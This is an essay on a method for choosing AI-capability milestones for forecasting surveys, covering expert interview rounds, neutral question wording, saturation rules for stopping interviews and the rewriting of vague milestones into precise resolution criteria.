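# Using rounds of open-ended interviews to choose AI milestones for a forecasting survey

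## What the method is and why a forecasting survey may need it

A forecasting survey asks people when an event will happen, or how likely it is to happen by a given year. Several such surveys cover artificial intelligence (AI). AI Impacts, a research group, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to forecast well, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and others. LEAP's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked, among other things, about timelines for a "rapid AI progress" scenario, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

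If the question in a forecasting survey is when AI will "automate AI research", the answers will be less useful if that phrase is unclear. One way to get clear descriptions of events is to base them on interviews. The survey team asks AI researchers open questions about what they expect, drafts descriptions from the answers, and takes the drafts back to the researchers. The team repeats this until the researchers put the events in the same order with similar gaps between them, even if they disagree on dates.

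A *milestone* is a described AI capability or event whose arrival date respondents forecast. For example, "AI can run a research project from idea to result" is a milestone, but it is vague without *resolution criteria*, the rules for deciding whether and when AI has reached it. These would specify which projects count, how good the result must be, and who judges it. In an *open-ended interview*, the expert answers in their own words instead of picking from a list. A *round* is one set of these interviews followed by a revision of the questions.

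A *median forecast* usually combines two medians. Each respondent names the year by which they give the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived, which is the median of their own forecast, and the survey team then takes the median of those years. Alexander Kruel, who interviewed 37 experts from 2011 onward, asked by what year they gave human-level AI a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance, assuming no global catastrophe interfered. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) reports medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070. So about half of those who answered in full put their 50% year at 2035 or earlier, but readers can't tell from the median what each respondent took "human-level" to mean.

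### The cycle

1. **Ask open questions.** The team asks each researcher how they expect AI to develop and what they would notice along the way, without offering a list of events.
2. **Group the answers.** Different words for the same development go together. The same word for different developments goes into separate groups.
3. **Draft milestones.** Each group becomes one or more written descriptions, with a first attempt at resolution criteria.
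4. **Ask again.** The team takes the drafts to the earlier interviewees, and preferably to some new ones, asks what each description means to them, and has them order and date the milestones.
5. **Measure agreement.** Ordering agreement is how far the experts expect the same sequence. Spacing agreement is how far they expect similar gaps, in years or as ratios of waiting time.
6. **Revise.** Where two experts order a pair of milestones differently, the team finds out whether they picture the same things. If they don't, it rewords or splits the milestone and returns to step 4. If they do, it leaves the wording alone and records the disagreement.
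7. **Stop** once another round changes little.
8. **Launch the survey**, with the wording frozen, to a larger group.

Revising the milestones is the easiest step to get wrong. An interviewer who wants agreement can get it by making a milestone so vague that nobody objects, or by cutting every milestone people disagree about. The resulting survey would look tidy but hide the disagreements its readers want to know about.

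A team that rewrites its milestones also loses the ability to compare new answers with earlier ones. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that ESPAI has kept its questions almost identical from year to year so that changes in the answers reflect changes in opinion. Repeated interview rounds therefore suit a new survey, or new questions in an existing one, better than an ongoing series.

### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about words

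Suppose a survey at the end of 2026 asks when AI will automate AI research. Ana, an AI researcher, answers 2030. Her colleague Ben answers 2042. A reader would assume that Ana expects much faster AI progress than Ben does.

An interviewer who asks Ana and Ben what they had in mind might learn that Ana pictured AI running whole research projects while people choose which projects to run, and that Ben pictured a company with no human researchers left. The interviewer then asks both of them when they expect each milestone. Ana says 2030 for the first and 2034 for the second. Ben says 2034 and 2042.

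Ana and Ben's answers were twelve years apart partly because they took the phrase "automate AI research" to mean different events. When they date the same event, they differ by four years on whole projects and by eight on the company without researchers. The phrase accounts for four of the twelve years if one uses Ana's dates for the two events, and for eight if one uses Ben's. The two causes are easier to separate using waiting times, counted from the end of 2026. Ana expects to wait 4 years for whole projects and 8 for the company without researchers, and Ben expects 8 and 16. Ben's original answer was a wait four times as long as Ana's. A factor of two arose because he pictured an event that both of them think takes twice as long to reach as the one she pictured. The other factor of two is a real disagreement about AI, since Ben expects both events to take twice as long as Ana does.

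The numbers are invented, and real experts will rarely split so neatly. But a closed questionnaire, with fixed questions and fixed kinds of answer, would have recorded only 2030 and 2042. Adding respondents wouldn't help, because if a thousand people interpreted the question as Ana did and a thousand as Ben did, the median would be very precise but would still combine answers to two different questions.

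Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that there is little agreement on what "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) means, and people in computer science, cognitive science, policy and ethics often have their own definitions. One test, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, is whether a machine can walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. An expert with that test in mind is forecasting robotics, and could reasonably give a date many years earlier or later than an expert who is thinking of office work done on a computer.

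Narrower phrases have the same problem. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, started from an existing definition of automated AI research as systems that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. They loosened it to systems that "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models, because they wanted interviewees to describe their own scenario without being led to one. The looser definition suited an opening conversation, but it would not work as a survey question, because some respondents would put the date in the past and others would give the date when they expect AI to be able to replace any remote research worker.

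The wording of a question can also greatly change the median forecast. In the 2023 ESPAI, the median forecasts for machines outperforming people at all tasks and for the automation of all occupations were 69 years apart.

Fixed options can also force respondents to choose an answer they don't believe. One LEAP question had respondents choose between slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for progress up to the end of 2030. A critic objected, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, that these were the only options. A respondent who expected something outside all three could not choose "none of these". An open question asked beforehand might have revealed the missing scenario.

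Much of the disagreement may still be about AI progress itself rather than the meaning of words. Danny Hernandez, who measured AI progress at OpenAI and later worked at Anthropic, complained in a 2020 interview, Koehler, Wiblin and Harris's *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, that people talk past each other, with some discussing what AI can do now and others what it might do later. In Clearer Thinking's *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023), he repeated the complaint and added that people's extrapolations even a year or two ahead often differ by ten or a hundred times as much as their views of current models. This is a rough impression, but if it is anywhere near right, a large disagreement will remain after the terms are clarified, and the survey should report it.

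A test that Hernandez uses for forecasting in general can help an interviewer tell which kind of disagreement they are looking at. He tries to summarise an expert's view well enough that the expert accepts the summary as basically right. If Ana and Ben each accept the interviewer's account of what they picture, and each then estimates a date for both pictures, any remaining disagreement is probably about AI. More thorough ways to find the source of a disagreement take much more time. In one project from 2023, 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, according to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Few survey teams could ask busy researchers for that much time on every question.

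The interviews are worth doing when the event that matters has no agreed test, as is true of most events people care about. A survey that asks when an AI system will score 90% on a named test doesn't need them, because the respondents already have the same event in mind.

### Why agree on order and spacing

If experts agree on the order of the milestones and the gaps between them, they have a common scale for forecasting dates. Ana and Ben can then disagree about how far along that scale AI is, or how fast it is moving, and still mean the same thing by each milestone.

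Here are their forecasts again, with an earlier milestone added:

| | AI finishes a week-long research task | AI runs whole research projects | No human researchers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2028 | 2030 | 2034 |
| Ben | 2030 | 2034 | 2042 |

Both interviewees put the milestones in the same order. The gaps in years differ, but both expect each milestone to take twice as long to reach as the one before it, counting from the end of 2026. A single number can therefore describe their whole disagreement, because Ben expects the wait for every milestone to be twice as long as the other interviewee does. If Ben had put the milestones in a different order, no single number could describe the disagreement, and the interviewer would have to ask why the orders differed.

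The common scale also means that early milestones can help forecasters update their dates for later ones. Say the week-long task arrives at the end of 2028, two years before Ben expected it. If he concludes that progress is twice as fast as he had assumed, and keeps his ratios, his date for the last milestone moves from 2042 to 2034. If he keeps his gaps in years instead, it moves to 2040. If he decides that week-long tasks were easier than he had thought, it hardly moves. Agreement on spacing doesn't settle which of these is right. An early milestone is evidence about a later one only if the same things are holding both back, and the interviewer has to ask about that separately.

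There is little evidence on whether experts agree about the order in which AI will reach milestones, and it points both ways. At AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, 21 attendees estimated when AI would reach each milestone on a preset list. The list included passing third grade, passing the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge can't tell from a person's) and doing Nobel-quality work. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that the attendees agreed on little about the order, except that "super human" AI would not come before the rest. That exception is almost uninformative, because it more or less follows from the meaning of "super human". On the other milestones, the attendees may have disagreed about AI, or they may have interpreted the milestones differently. For example, "passing third grade" could mean passing the written tests or coping with a classroom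 for a year, which are very different achievements for a machine.

Field and colleagues found more agreement when they supplied no list. They asked 25 researchers open-ended questions in interviews in August and September 2025, and 17 described a similar path: AI first speeds up programming, then takes over parts of research under human direction, then runs complete research cycles. The researchers' timelines differed. The method is meant to find this pattern of a shared order with different dates.

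The similarity among the 17 accounts is encouraging, but it falls well short of agreement on the order of milestones. Field and colleagues judged which accounts were similar, and the other eight researchers may have held another view or not described a sequence. The boundary between stages is also unclear. The paper illustrates the stage where AI speeds up research by quoting a participant who expects a tool that adds "5x" to their coding speed. It illustrates the stage where AI handles parts of research on its own by quoting the same participant, who expects "three to five times my speed". A survey could not use these two stages as they stand, because nobody could tell when the first had ended and the second begun. Four interviewees suggested the length of task that AI can complete as a firmer measure, running from one or two hours of software work at the time to research projects of 40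 hours or more.

Judging how far apart milestones are is harder than putting them in order. When his interviewer asked whether AI progress was linear, Hernandez answered that it is hard to say without crisply defined units. He thought that people can more easily say which of two results is more impressive. That suggests an interviewer should settle the order of the milestones before asking about the gaps between them.

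### Where the method comes from

No single publication appears to set out the whole cycle. It is put together from practices that different groups have documented separately.

The interview with Hernandez comes closest to an early statement of the reasoning. Besides his test of restating an expert's view, he recommends asking people what they would have to see, five years from now, to be convinced that progress had been slow or fast, which is close to asking them for milestones. He also says that Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, decided in advance to start working on AI policy once a machine had beaten people at the board game Go. But Koehler and colleagues record no rounds of interviews or milestone survey, so the method can't be credited to Hernandez.

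The Delphi method is related but much older. Experts answer a series of questionnaires and see a summary of the group's answers before each new round. The first published Delphi study, Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (RAND Corporation, 1964), forecast scientific and technological breakthroughs. Some Delphi studies begin with an open question. In *A ten-year Delphi forecast in the electronics industry*, panel members first describe, in their own words, specific events they expect. They then estimate when the events will happen, see the panel's median and quartile dates and the reasons people gave, and answer again.

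The interview cycle and the electronics study both start with open-ended questions and proceed in rounds, but they use the rounds to revise different things. In the electronics study, the panel reconsiders its dates for a fixed set of events, and a member may move towards the median because of a good argument or just because it is the median. In the interview cycle, the team reconsiders the events themselves. No expert needs to see anyone else's dates, so any spread that remains at the end is more likely to reflect the experts' own views.

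AI surveys have used other parts of the method. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people to generate forecasting questions, which it arranged in "conditional trees", where the forecast of a late outcome depends on whether earlier events happen. LEAP has asked its panel to list AI's cognitive limitations in free text, then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next wave. The ESPAI team asked people to say aloud what they thought the questions meant as they took a draft of the survey. Another team, preparing a survey of AI safety and governance researchers, revised its questions over about ten such sessions, according to *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*.

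None of these projects appears to have checked whether the experts' orderings became more similar from one draft to the next. It is a reasonable guess that redrafting makes them more similar, and a team that runs the cycle will be testing whether it does.

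## Conducting the first open-ended interviews

The first round of interviews should give the team a list of events that experts expect, with some idea of what has to come before each event and how to tell that it has happened. Field and colleagues interviewed each participant for 40 to 60 minutes and asked which milestones would show that AI was automating AI research. The answers give a fair idea of how much to expect from a first round.

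### The milestones researchers named

Milestones, or evidence that would change the participant's mind, come up in 22 of the 25 transcripts. Coding ability was the most common suggestion, with eight mentions. Five were of "existence proofs", demonstrations that AI can do something at all, even if unreliably. Some of the suggestions were quite specific:

| Suggested milestone | Who suggested it |
|---|---|
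| AI writes 10,000 lines of code without a mistake | Professor in China |
| AI completes software tasks that take a person 40 hours | Researcher at a frontier AI company |
| AI trains a language model with 7 billion parameters almost unaided | Researcher at a nonprofit |
| AI proposes a new way to refine trained models and shows that it works at a scale of 30 billion parameters | PhD student |
| AI gets better at judging research ideas in areas missing from its training data | Researcher at a large technology company |
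| Nobody can understand how the model works at all | Researcher at a frontier AI company |

The 40-hour milestone is the closest to a survey question. The researcher who suggested it relied on METR, a nonprofit that measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in human working time. The researcher assumed that this length doubles every four months and that 40 hours was about five doublings away, which puts the milestone about 20 months out, in spring 2027. The milestone about understanding is the furthest from ready, because a respondent who thinks that nobody understands today's models would say it has already been reached.

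The researchers disagreed about whether there is already a clear path to automated research. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) reports that 12 of the 21 who addressed the question expected scaling trends to be enough. Researchers at frontier companies mostly took this view, while academics more often expected automation to require a conceptual breakthrough. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected AI to find the ideas harder. Two thought AI would produce ideas easily but struggle to tell good ones from bad.

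These disagreements carried over into the milestones in at least two cases. The researcher who planned around METR's trend chose a point on that trend. The PhD student, who doubted that current language models could come up with a paradigm-shifting idea, chose a milestone that requires a new idea. Both named the events that would matter most given their own view of what is hard.

Owen (2024) had interviewed eight researchers for an hour each on behalf of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, and *Automation of AI R&D* reports a similar mix of agreement and disagreement. Two of the eight expected that within five years AI agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions, which might do half or more of their current work. Two expected only modest help, and the other four were in between. But all eight expected AI to take over coding and debugging sooner than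 forming hypotheses or interpreting results. The researchers again agreed on the order but not the dates, although the sample is small and the order has only two steps.

Suggestions can also go out of date before the survey starts. Writing in August 2026, about a year after the interviews, Field noted that AI had already passed some of the milestones. For example, participants had suggested an AI system that trains a new model by itself. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has since built a setup in which an agent changes the code, trains a model, keeps or discards the change, and repeats. A team that takes a year over its rounds should check whether AI has already passed any of its milestones before launching the survey.

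### Whom to interview

One task Owen showed his interviewees was to replace a component of a language model with a more efficient version, retrain the model and measure the result. One interviewee said an AI able to do this kind of work would automate 60% of their time. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

If a team had interviewed only people like the first researcher, its milestone would have looked important and well defined. But when AI reached it, those people would say that the automation of research was under way, while people like the second researcher would say that not much had happened. The main problem with drawing the sample from one circle is that its members share assumptions about what is hard, so they don't notice when a milestone depends on those assumptions. The second researcher also offered a better test, which was to find the fault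 when code produces no error message but the results are mathematically wrong. The first might well have accepted that test too.

The team needs to interview people who build AI systems, people who doubt that AI will progress as fast or matter as much as the builders expect, and people who forecast for a living or as a serious hobby.

People who build AI systems know what current systems fail at, and they often see results before anyone else. Interviewees gave Field three explanations for why people at the companies expect faster progress than people at universities: those who believe in the technology go to work at the companies, company staff have watched their own systems beat expectations, and companies gain from exaggerating to investors. The first and third would make the builders' forecasts too optimistic, and the second would make them better informed. The interviews can't show which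 matters most.

Academics, by contrast, are under pressure to be sceptical. A professor told Field and colleagues that scepticism is part of academic culture, and a PhD student said that anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion (AI improving itself faster and faster) risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Interviewing a few academics is therefore not enough to represent the sceptics. The team should look for sceptics who can say what AI would have to do to change their minds.

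Forecasters are useful because they have a track record on questions other than AGI, and because they are used to specifying exactly what would settle a question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points out that AI experts have no track record on predicting AGI, however much they know about AI. Forecasters have none on AGI either.

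The usual ways of finding interviewees favour people who already take the topic seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. Of those 25, seven came from literature searches for terms such as "recursive self-improvement", eight from conference workshops, and ten from personal contacts and recommendations. The final group had 11 current or former researchers at frontier companies and nine academics, but only one forecasting researcher. This is still a better spread than in most such studies. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025) draws on interviews with five researchers from the interviewers' professional networks, and acknowledges that they probably represent people who expect fairly quick progress.

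*Big Picture AI Safety* reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts, but nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a historically influential organisation in the field, was available. Many interviewees criticised MIRI, and the interviewer had little chance to hear its side. Repeated criticism of a group is a reason to try harder to interview one of its members.

An easy way to find a wider range of interviewees is to ask for names at the end of each interview. Field and colleagues asked for people who had thought deeply about the subject, might have a different angle or might disagree with the interviewee. Asking only for people who had thought deeply would probably have led to more people like the interviewee. The team should also avoid interviewing many people from one employer, since participants reported that their colleagues tended to think as they did.

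### An interview guide

The interview guide below takes about an hour. It combines questions from the published studies with a few needed for a milestone survey.

| Question | What the answer is for |
|---|---|
| What does a normal week of your work involve, and which parts does AI already do? | Starts from things the expert knows first-hand |
| What do you expect AI to do next that it can't do now? And after that? | Gives events in the expert's own words and order |
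| What would have to happen before that? Could it happen without it? | Separates real prerequisites from things that just tend to come earlier |
| What would surprise you over the next two years, either by happening or by not happening? | Shows which expectations the expert holds firmly |
| What would convince you that it had happened? What might fool other people but not you? | Gives a first draft of the resolution criteria |
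| Here are some milestones that other people have suggested. What does each one mean to you? | Tests existing ideas, once the expert has run out of their own |
| Who would disagree with you? | Finds the next interviewee |
| Has anything in this conversation changed your mind? | Records the interviewer's influence |

The question about prerequisites needs its second half because an interviewee who expects one milestone before another may not think the first is necessary for the second. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo predicted that an AI system would publish theoretical physics papers before it could run autonomously for a month. He might have meant that the papers are a necessary step, or only that they are easier. If they are only easier, AI could still reach the two milestones in the other order, and a delay to the papers needn't delay month-long autonomy. A researcher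 at a frontier company gave Field and colleagues what sounds more like a true prerequisite, arguing that a model has to be able to evaluate and rank its own answers before it can improve itself.

The question about proof often shows that experts have different standards. The nonprofit researcher who suggested the 7-billion-parameter model would have accepted a system that couldn't do the task reliably. But several of Owen's interviewees saw unreliability as a main obstacle to automation, because a person who has to check all of an AI's work may save no time. Unless the milestone includes a required success rate, experts with these two views will forecast dates for different events.

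The interviewer can ask for dates after the expert has described the events. In the first round the team mainly needs to learn what the events are, and an expert who has already committed to a year may start choosing milestones that fit it.

The order of the questions also matters because experts can infer from a list of milestones what kind of answer the interviewer wants. Owen first asked researchers about their own work and their predictions, and only then showed them his prepared tasks, which all tested AI agents working alone. Before seeing the tasks, six of the eight mostly expected better assistants for human researchers. Afterwards, six of the eight said that an AI able to do the tasks would automate a substantial part of their work. Both answers are informative, and they are consistent, since someone can think that an event is unlikely within five years and that it would matter a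 great deal. If Owen had shown the tasks first, he might have heard much less about assistants.

Field and colleagues instead asked about milestones in their seventh question, after asking in the fourth whether the participant had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI drives very rapid progress. For anyone who hadn't, the interviewer described a sequence in which AI first does research tasks under human direction, then carries out open-ended research by itself, and finally improves itself far beyond human ability. This sequence is close to the path that 17 of the participants described. Participants had already said what they expected in answer to the second and third questions, so the scenario can't explain all of the agreement. But it could have shaped the milestones, and a team that wants to measure agreement between experts should not describe a sequence to them first.

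Interviewers also have to decide how closely to follow their list of questions. *Big Picture AI Safety* used a standard list about what will happen, what the AI safety community should do and what mistakes it has made. The first question defined human-level AI as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human. Participants often called this a bad definition and answered a question they liked better. Such responses are useful for a milestone survey, so the interviewer should write down both the objection and the preferred definition.

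Even with the standard list, the answers were not easy to count, because the interviewer gradually changed the questions in response to feedback and not every topic came up in every interview. Seven people said that the first human-level AI would be roughly a scaled-up language model, and four said it would be quite different. The other six can't be assigned to either side. A team that wants to count answers should ask everyone in a round the same core questions and save improvements for the next round.

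### Neutral and leading follow-ups

A leading follow-up contains an answer. Suppose that an expert says, "AI will soon do most of the work on an experiment." The interviewer could reply in several ways:

| Leading | Neutral |
|---|---|
| So researchers will only choose the ideas? | Which parts of the work do you have in mind? |
| Wouldn't that speed up progress enormously? | What would change as a result, if anything? |
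| Do you mean before 2030? | When do you expect that, if at all? |
| Isn't reliability still a problem? | What could prevent it? |

Most experts will agree with a leading question if it is close enough to what they think, and the interviewer's phrase then goes into the notes as the expert's view. If the interviewer uses the same phrase with everyone, the experts will seem to agree with each other.

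Forethought's published script has good and bad examples. The interviewers asked five researchers to imagine a company where 30 AI copies replace each employee and every copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person. They then asked what would still hold research up. "Any other bottlenecks you haven't mentioned?" is a good follow-up because it prompts further answers without suggesting any. The interviewers also had a list of possible efficiency gains. They brought it out late and skipped anything the researcher had already raised.

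For every bottleneck, the script has the interviewer ask whether abundant AI labour could get around it, but not whether it might be worse than the researcher first thought. Each question is reasonable by itself, but together they push the researcher's answers towards faster progress. One remedy is for the interviewer to ask what could slow something down whenever they ask what could speed it up.

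Neutral questions let experts say that they don't understand the question. When Forethought's interviewers asked how much faster experiments would run if none of them ever had bugs, the estimates ranged from 5% faster to between two and five times as fast. The researchers also said that the answer depends on what counts as a bug, which on a broad definition includes running an experiment to answer a misguided question. Some of the spread may therefore come from researchers interpreting the word "bug" differently.

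### When to stop interviewing

Interview researchers use the term *saturation* for the point where further interviews add little or nothing new. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) gives a rule for finding it. The team counts the distinct ideas in the first four to six interviews. It then counts the new ideas in each run of two or three further interviews and divides that number by the first count. It stops when the result falls to 5%, or to zero under a stricter rule.

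Suppose the first six interviews produce 40 different milestones, and interviews 7 to 11 add 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 more. With runs of two, interviews 7 and 8 add 5 new milestones, or 12.5% of the base. Each run starts one interview later than the last, so the next three runs add 10%, 7.5% and 5%, and the team can stop after the eleventh interview. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes an older rule, which is to analyse about ten interviews and then continue until three in a row add nothing.

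A few interviews are usually enough to hear the common ideas, but rarer ones take more. If a share *p* of experts would raise an idea, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen interviewees raises it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With six interviews, the chance is more than 99% for an idea that 55% of experts would raise, but only 47% for an idea that 10% would raise. With 25 interviews, the chance of hearing the rarer idea is 93%. Real interviewees are not a random sample, so these figures are only a rough guide.

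People also don't mention everything they believe. Two participants in Field and colleagues' study named companies keeping their best models to themselves as a milestone before the interviewer raised the subject. When the interviewer later asked about it, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to do this. An idea can be common among experts but rarely come up when they are asked for milestones, which is a good reason to show them a list at the end of the interview.

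The team should apply the stopping rule separately to builders, sceptics and forecasters. If all the interviewees come from one circle, the interviews will soon stop producing new ideas, and the team could meet the rule without having talked to the right people. *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, a study of Australian aged care homes, similarly tracked new ideas among family carers as a separate group. Each group needs six interviews for the base and at least two more to check it, for a total of at least 24. That is about as many as Field and colleagues did, and it is within the 20 to 40 interviews that one cross-cultural study needed to find themes common to all of its sites.

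Interviews can still turn up new ideas after saturation. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* looked at five studies with between 30 and 70 interviews each. The studies reached 90% of their ideas after 15 to 23 interviews, but kept finding a few new ones until the last interview or close to it. In a milestone survey, a late idea could be the one that matters. One easy safeguard is to send a single open question to many more people. According to Ananya Karanam, a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. A similar question about milestones would allow no follow-ups, but it could show whether the interviews had missed something obvious.

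### How an interview changes the interviewee

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, presenting arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous and asking what they thought. Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of them to ask, "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?" According to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, 82 replied, and 51% of those said yes. In answer to a second question, 15% said the interview had caused them to do something new at work.

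These figures probably overstate how often a milestone interview would change people's beliefs. Gates was presenting a case, which a milestone interviewer should avoid. Some people may also have said yes out of politeness because the interviewer was the one asking, and they weren't asked which beliefs had changed or in which direction. The figures also weren't compared with answers from similar researchers who had no interview. The true figure for a neutral interview may be much lower, but it is unlikely to be zero. Many experts have never tried to put future AI capabilities in order, and spending an hour on it could change their views even if the interviewer doesn't argue for anything.

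Neither the researchers' timelines nor their sympathy for the arguments predicted whether the interview would have a lasting effect on them, and there was only a hint that newcomers to the subject were affected more. People who said during the interview that they had changed their minds were more likely to report a lasting effect months later, with a correlation of 0.49, so the guide ends by asking whether they have changed their minds.

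In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates suggests that people are more open to discussion when the interviewer is friendly, knows the arguments and has some standing among researchers. These qualities could also make an expert more willing to accept the interviewer's framing. If two people share the interviewing, the team can at least check whether their interviews produce different milestones.

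What interviewees learn in the first round can affect their answers in the second. For example, Ana might hear the interviewer say "whole research projects" in the first round and use the phrase herself in the second. Her answers would then fit the draft milestones better, and the team could take this as a sign that its wording has improved. To check whether it has, the team should include some new people in every round and compare their orderings with those of the returning interviewees. If only the returning interviewees agree with each other, they may have learned the team's vocabulary, but if the newcomers agree just as much, the wording is probably the reason.

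The final survey has the same problem, but how much it matters depends on the number of respondents. Twenty-five former interviewees can hardly move the median of 1,000 respondents, but they would make up over 40% of a panel of 60. Excluding them would remove some of the people who have thought hardest about the questions, so it is better to mark their responses and report the medians with and without them.

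## Turning interview answers into milestones and narrowing the list

After the first round, the team turns its transcripts into survey questions. It marks every capability an expert mentions, groups different descriptions of the same capability, and splits phrases that contain several ideas so that each draft milestone describes only one.

### Marking and grouping the answers

Suppose an expert says: "In a few years the AI does the research itself. You give it a direction, it runs the experiments and writes them up, and the big labs will mostly work like that because it's so much cheaper than hiring."

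This invented answer contains several claims. Running experiments and writing them up are capabilities. Whether the big labs mostly work that way is a question of adoption, which could come years after the capability. "Cheaper than hiring" is a condition that could apply to either. "You give it a direction" means that a person still chooses what to work on. So although the expert said that AI does the research itself, they are picturing AI running whole projects that people choose, as Ana did, and not Ben's company without researchers.

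An expert who talks about "end-to-end autonomy" might belong in the same group as this one, while another who says "the AI does the research itself" might belong with Ben. Two team members should group the answers separately, then compare results. If they put an answer in different groups, it is probably ambiguous, and they can ask the expert about it in the next round.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, has done something similar. In *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues used a literature review, expert interviews and a workshop to identify what prevents current AI systems from automating most cognitive work. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* pairs these limitations with evidence that would show progress. For example, a top journal accepting papers written by AI would be evidence of progress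 on original insight, and AI officially winning certain essay prizes would be evidence of progress on work that is hard to grade automatically.

These pairs are useful because experts often find it easier to say what AI can't do than to describe a future event. Pairing each limitation with evidence that someone has overcome it gives forecasters an event whose date they can estimate. But the institute mostly interviewed people who think that scaling up language models will be enough, so its list may leave out obstacles that sceptics would have named.

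### How LEAP turned free text into a closed question

LEAP has published its open questions and the closed questions that came out of them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts answered at least one of the first three surveys: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and about 1,400 members of the public. Panel members get five or six questions about once a month. Most questions come from papers, policy reports, prediction sites, advisers and respondents' suggestions, but a few start as open questions to the panel.

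In the first survey, LEAP asked panelists to name the main cognitive limitations of AI systems in 2025, and then the ones that AI experts would name by 2030. They could answer in prose or as a list. The team offered ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful answers in the survey, an inexpensive way to encourage rarer ideas. It told panelists that they were likely to win a prize for naming an important limitation that few others had mentioned but many would accept on reflection.

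The team sorted the answers into seven themes. In the second survey, it asked what percentage of LEAP's experts would agree, by the end of 2030, that each one was a serious limitation of the best AI systems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median forecasts of 277 experts:

| Limitation | Share of experts expected to call it serious |
|---|---|
| Metacognition (knowing what one does and doesn't know) and continual learning | 55% |
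| Generalising to new situations | 50% |
| Acting in the physical world | 50% |
| Hallucination, or making things up | 35% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% |
| Working with other AI systems | 30% |
| Long-term memory | 20% |

The open question gave hallucination, short task horizons and limited metacognition as examples of limitations, and two of the three are in the final list. Panelists might well have named those two anyway, since they are common complaints, but there is no way to check. As in the interviews, leaving examples out is safer.

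The top item in the table also combines two abilities. An AI system could learn on the job for a year and still not notice when it is wrong, so the 55% could refer to either ability or to both. AISI listed them separately, with poor awareness of one's own knowledge under reliability and learning on the job under adaptability. A good rule is to split a phrase whenever AI could plausibly do one part years before the other.

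To ask for an arrival date, the team would also have to rewrite each limitation as something AI can do. "Lack of long-term memory" could become "an AI assistant works with the same person for six months and still uses what it learned in the first week, without a reminder". LEAP didn't need this step because it asked about opinion on a fixed date. It used the same procedure for barriers to adopting AI, asking an open question in the second survey and listing eight barriers in the third.

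### Revising "AI does the research itself"

A draft milestone has to settle who does the task, how reliably, at what cost, and whether a demonstration is enough or AI has to be in wide use. "AI does the research itself" settles none of these. A first revision might be:

> AI can complete a research project in machine learning without human help, as well as a human researcher and at about the same cost.

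This is better, and many surveys would stop here. But two experts could still read it very differently, so the team revises it again:

> An AI system receives 20 written research questions in machine learning, each of which would take an experienced researcher in 2026 about three months. With no further human help, it designs and runs the experiments and writes a report on each question. Expert reviewers who don't know who wrote the reports judge at least 16 of the 20 to be sound and to answer the question. Running the AI system costs no more than paying the researcher to do the same projects.

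| | What the first revision left open | What the second revision settles |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Who chooses the question? Who restarts a crashed machine? | A person writes the question and AI does everything else |
| How reliably | As well as a student or a professor? Once, or usually? | Reviewers accept 16 of 20 reports |
| At what cost | Does the cost include computing for the experiments? | Running the AI costs at most a researcher's pay; the resolution criteria give both the same separate budget for experiments |
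| Demonstrated or in use | Does one private demonstration count? | The resolution criteria require a published test; wide use becomes a separate milestone |

The success rate applies to the whole project because the chance of making an error grows with the number of steps. If a project has 100 steps and the AI gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes all of them without a mistake only 37% of the time. One expert may take "99% reliable" to refer to single steps, and another may take it to refer to finished projects.

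The cost condition is easy to word ambiguously. In its scenarios for AI progress by 2030, LEAP counts a capability as achieved only if the computing costs no more than the salary of a suitable professional "using the same amount of time to attempt the task". If AI takes one hour to do a job that takes a person 40, the limit could be one hour's pay, based on the AI's time, or 40 hours' pay, based on the person's. LEAP probably means 40 hours' pay, but the wording allows both.

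The second revision also includes "in 2026" so that the milestone doesn't move as researchers get faster. If researchers use AI to work twice as fast in 2030, a project that takes them three months will be about twice as large as it is now. LEAP deals with this by comparing AI with professionals as they were in 2025. The comparison gets harder to make, though, as people forget how long things used to take.

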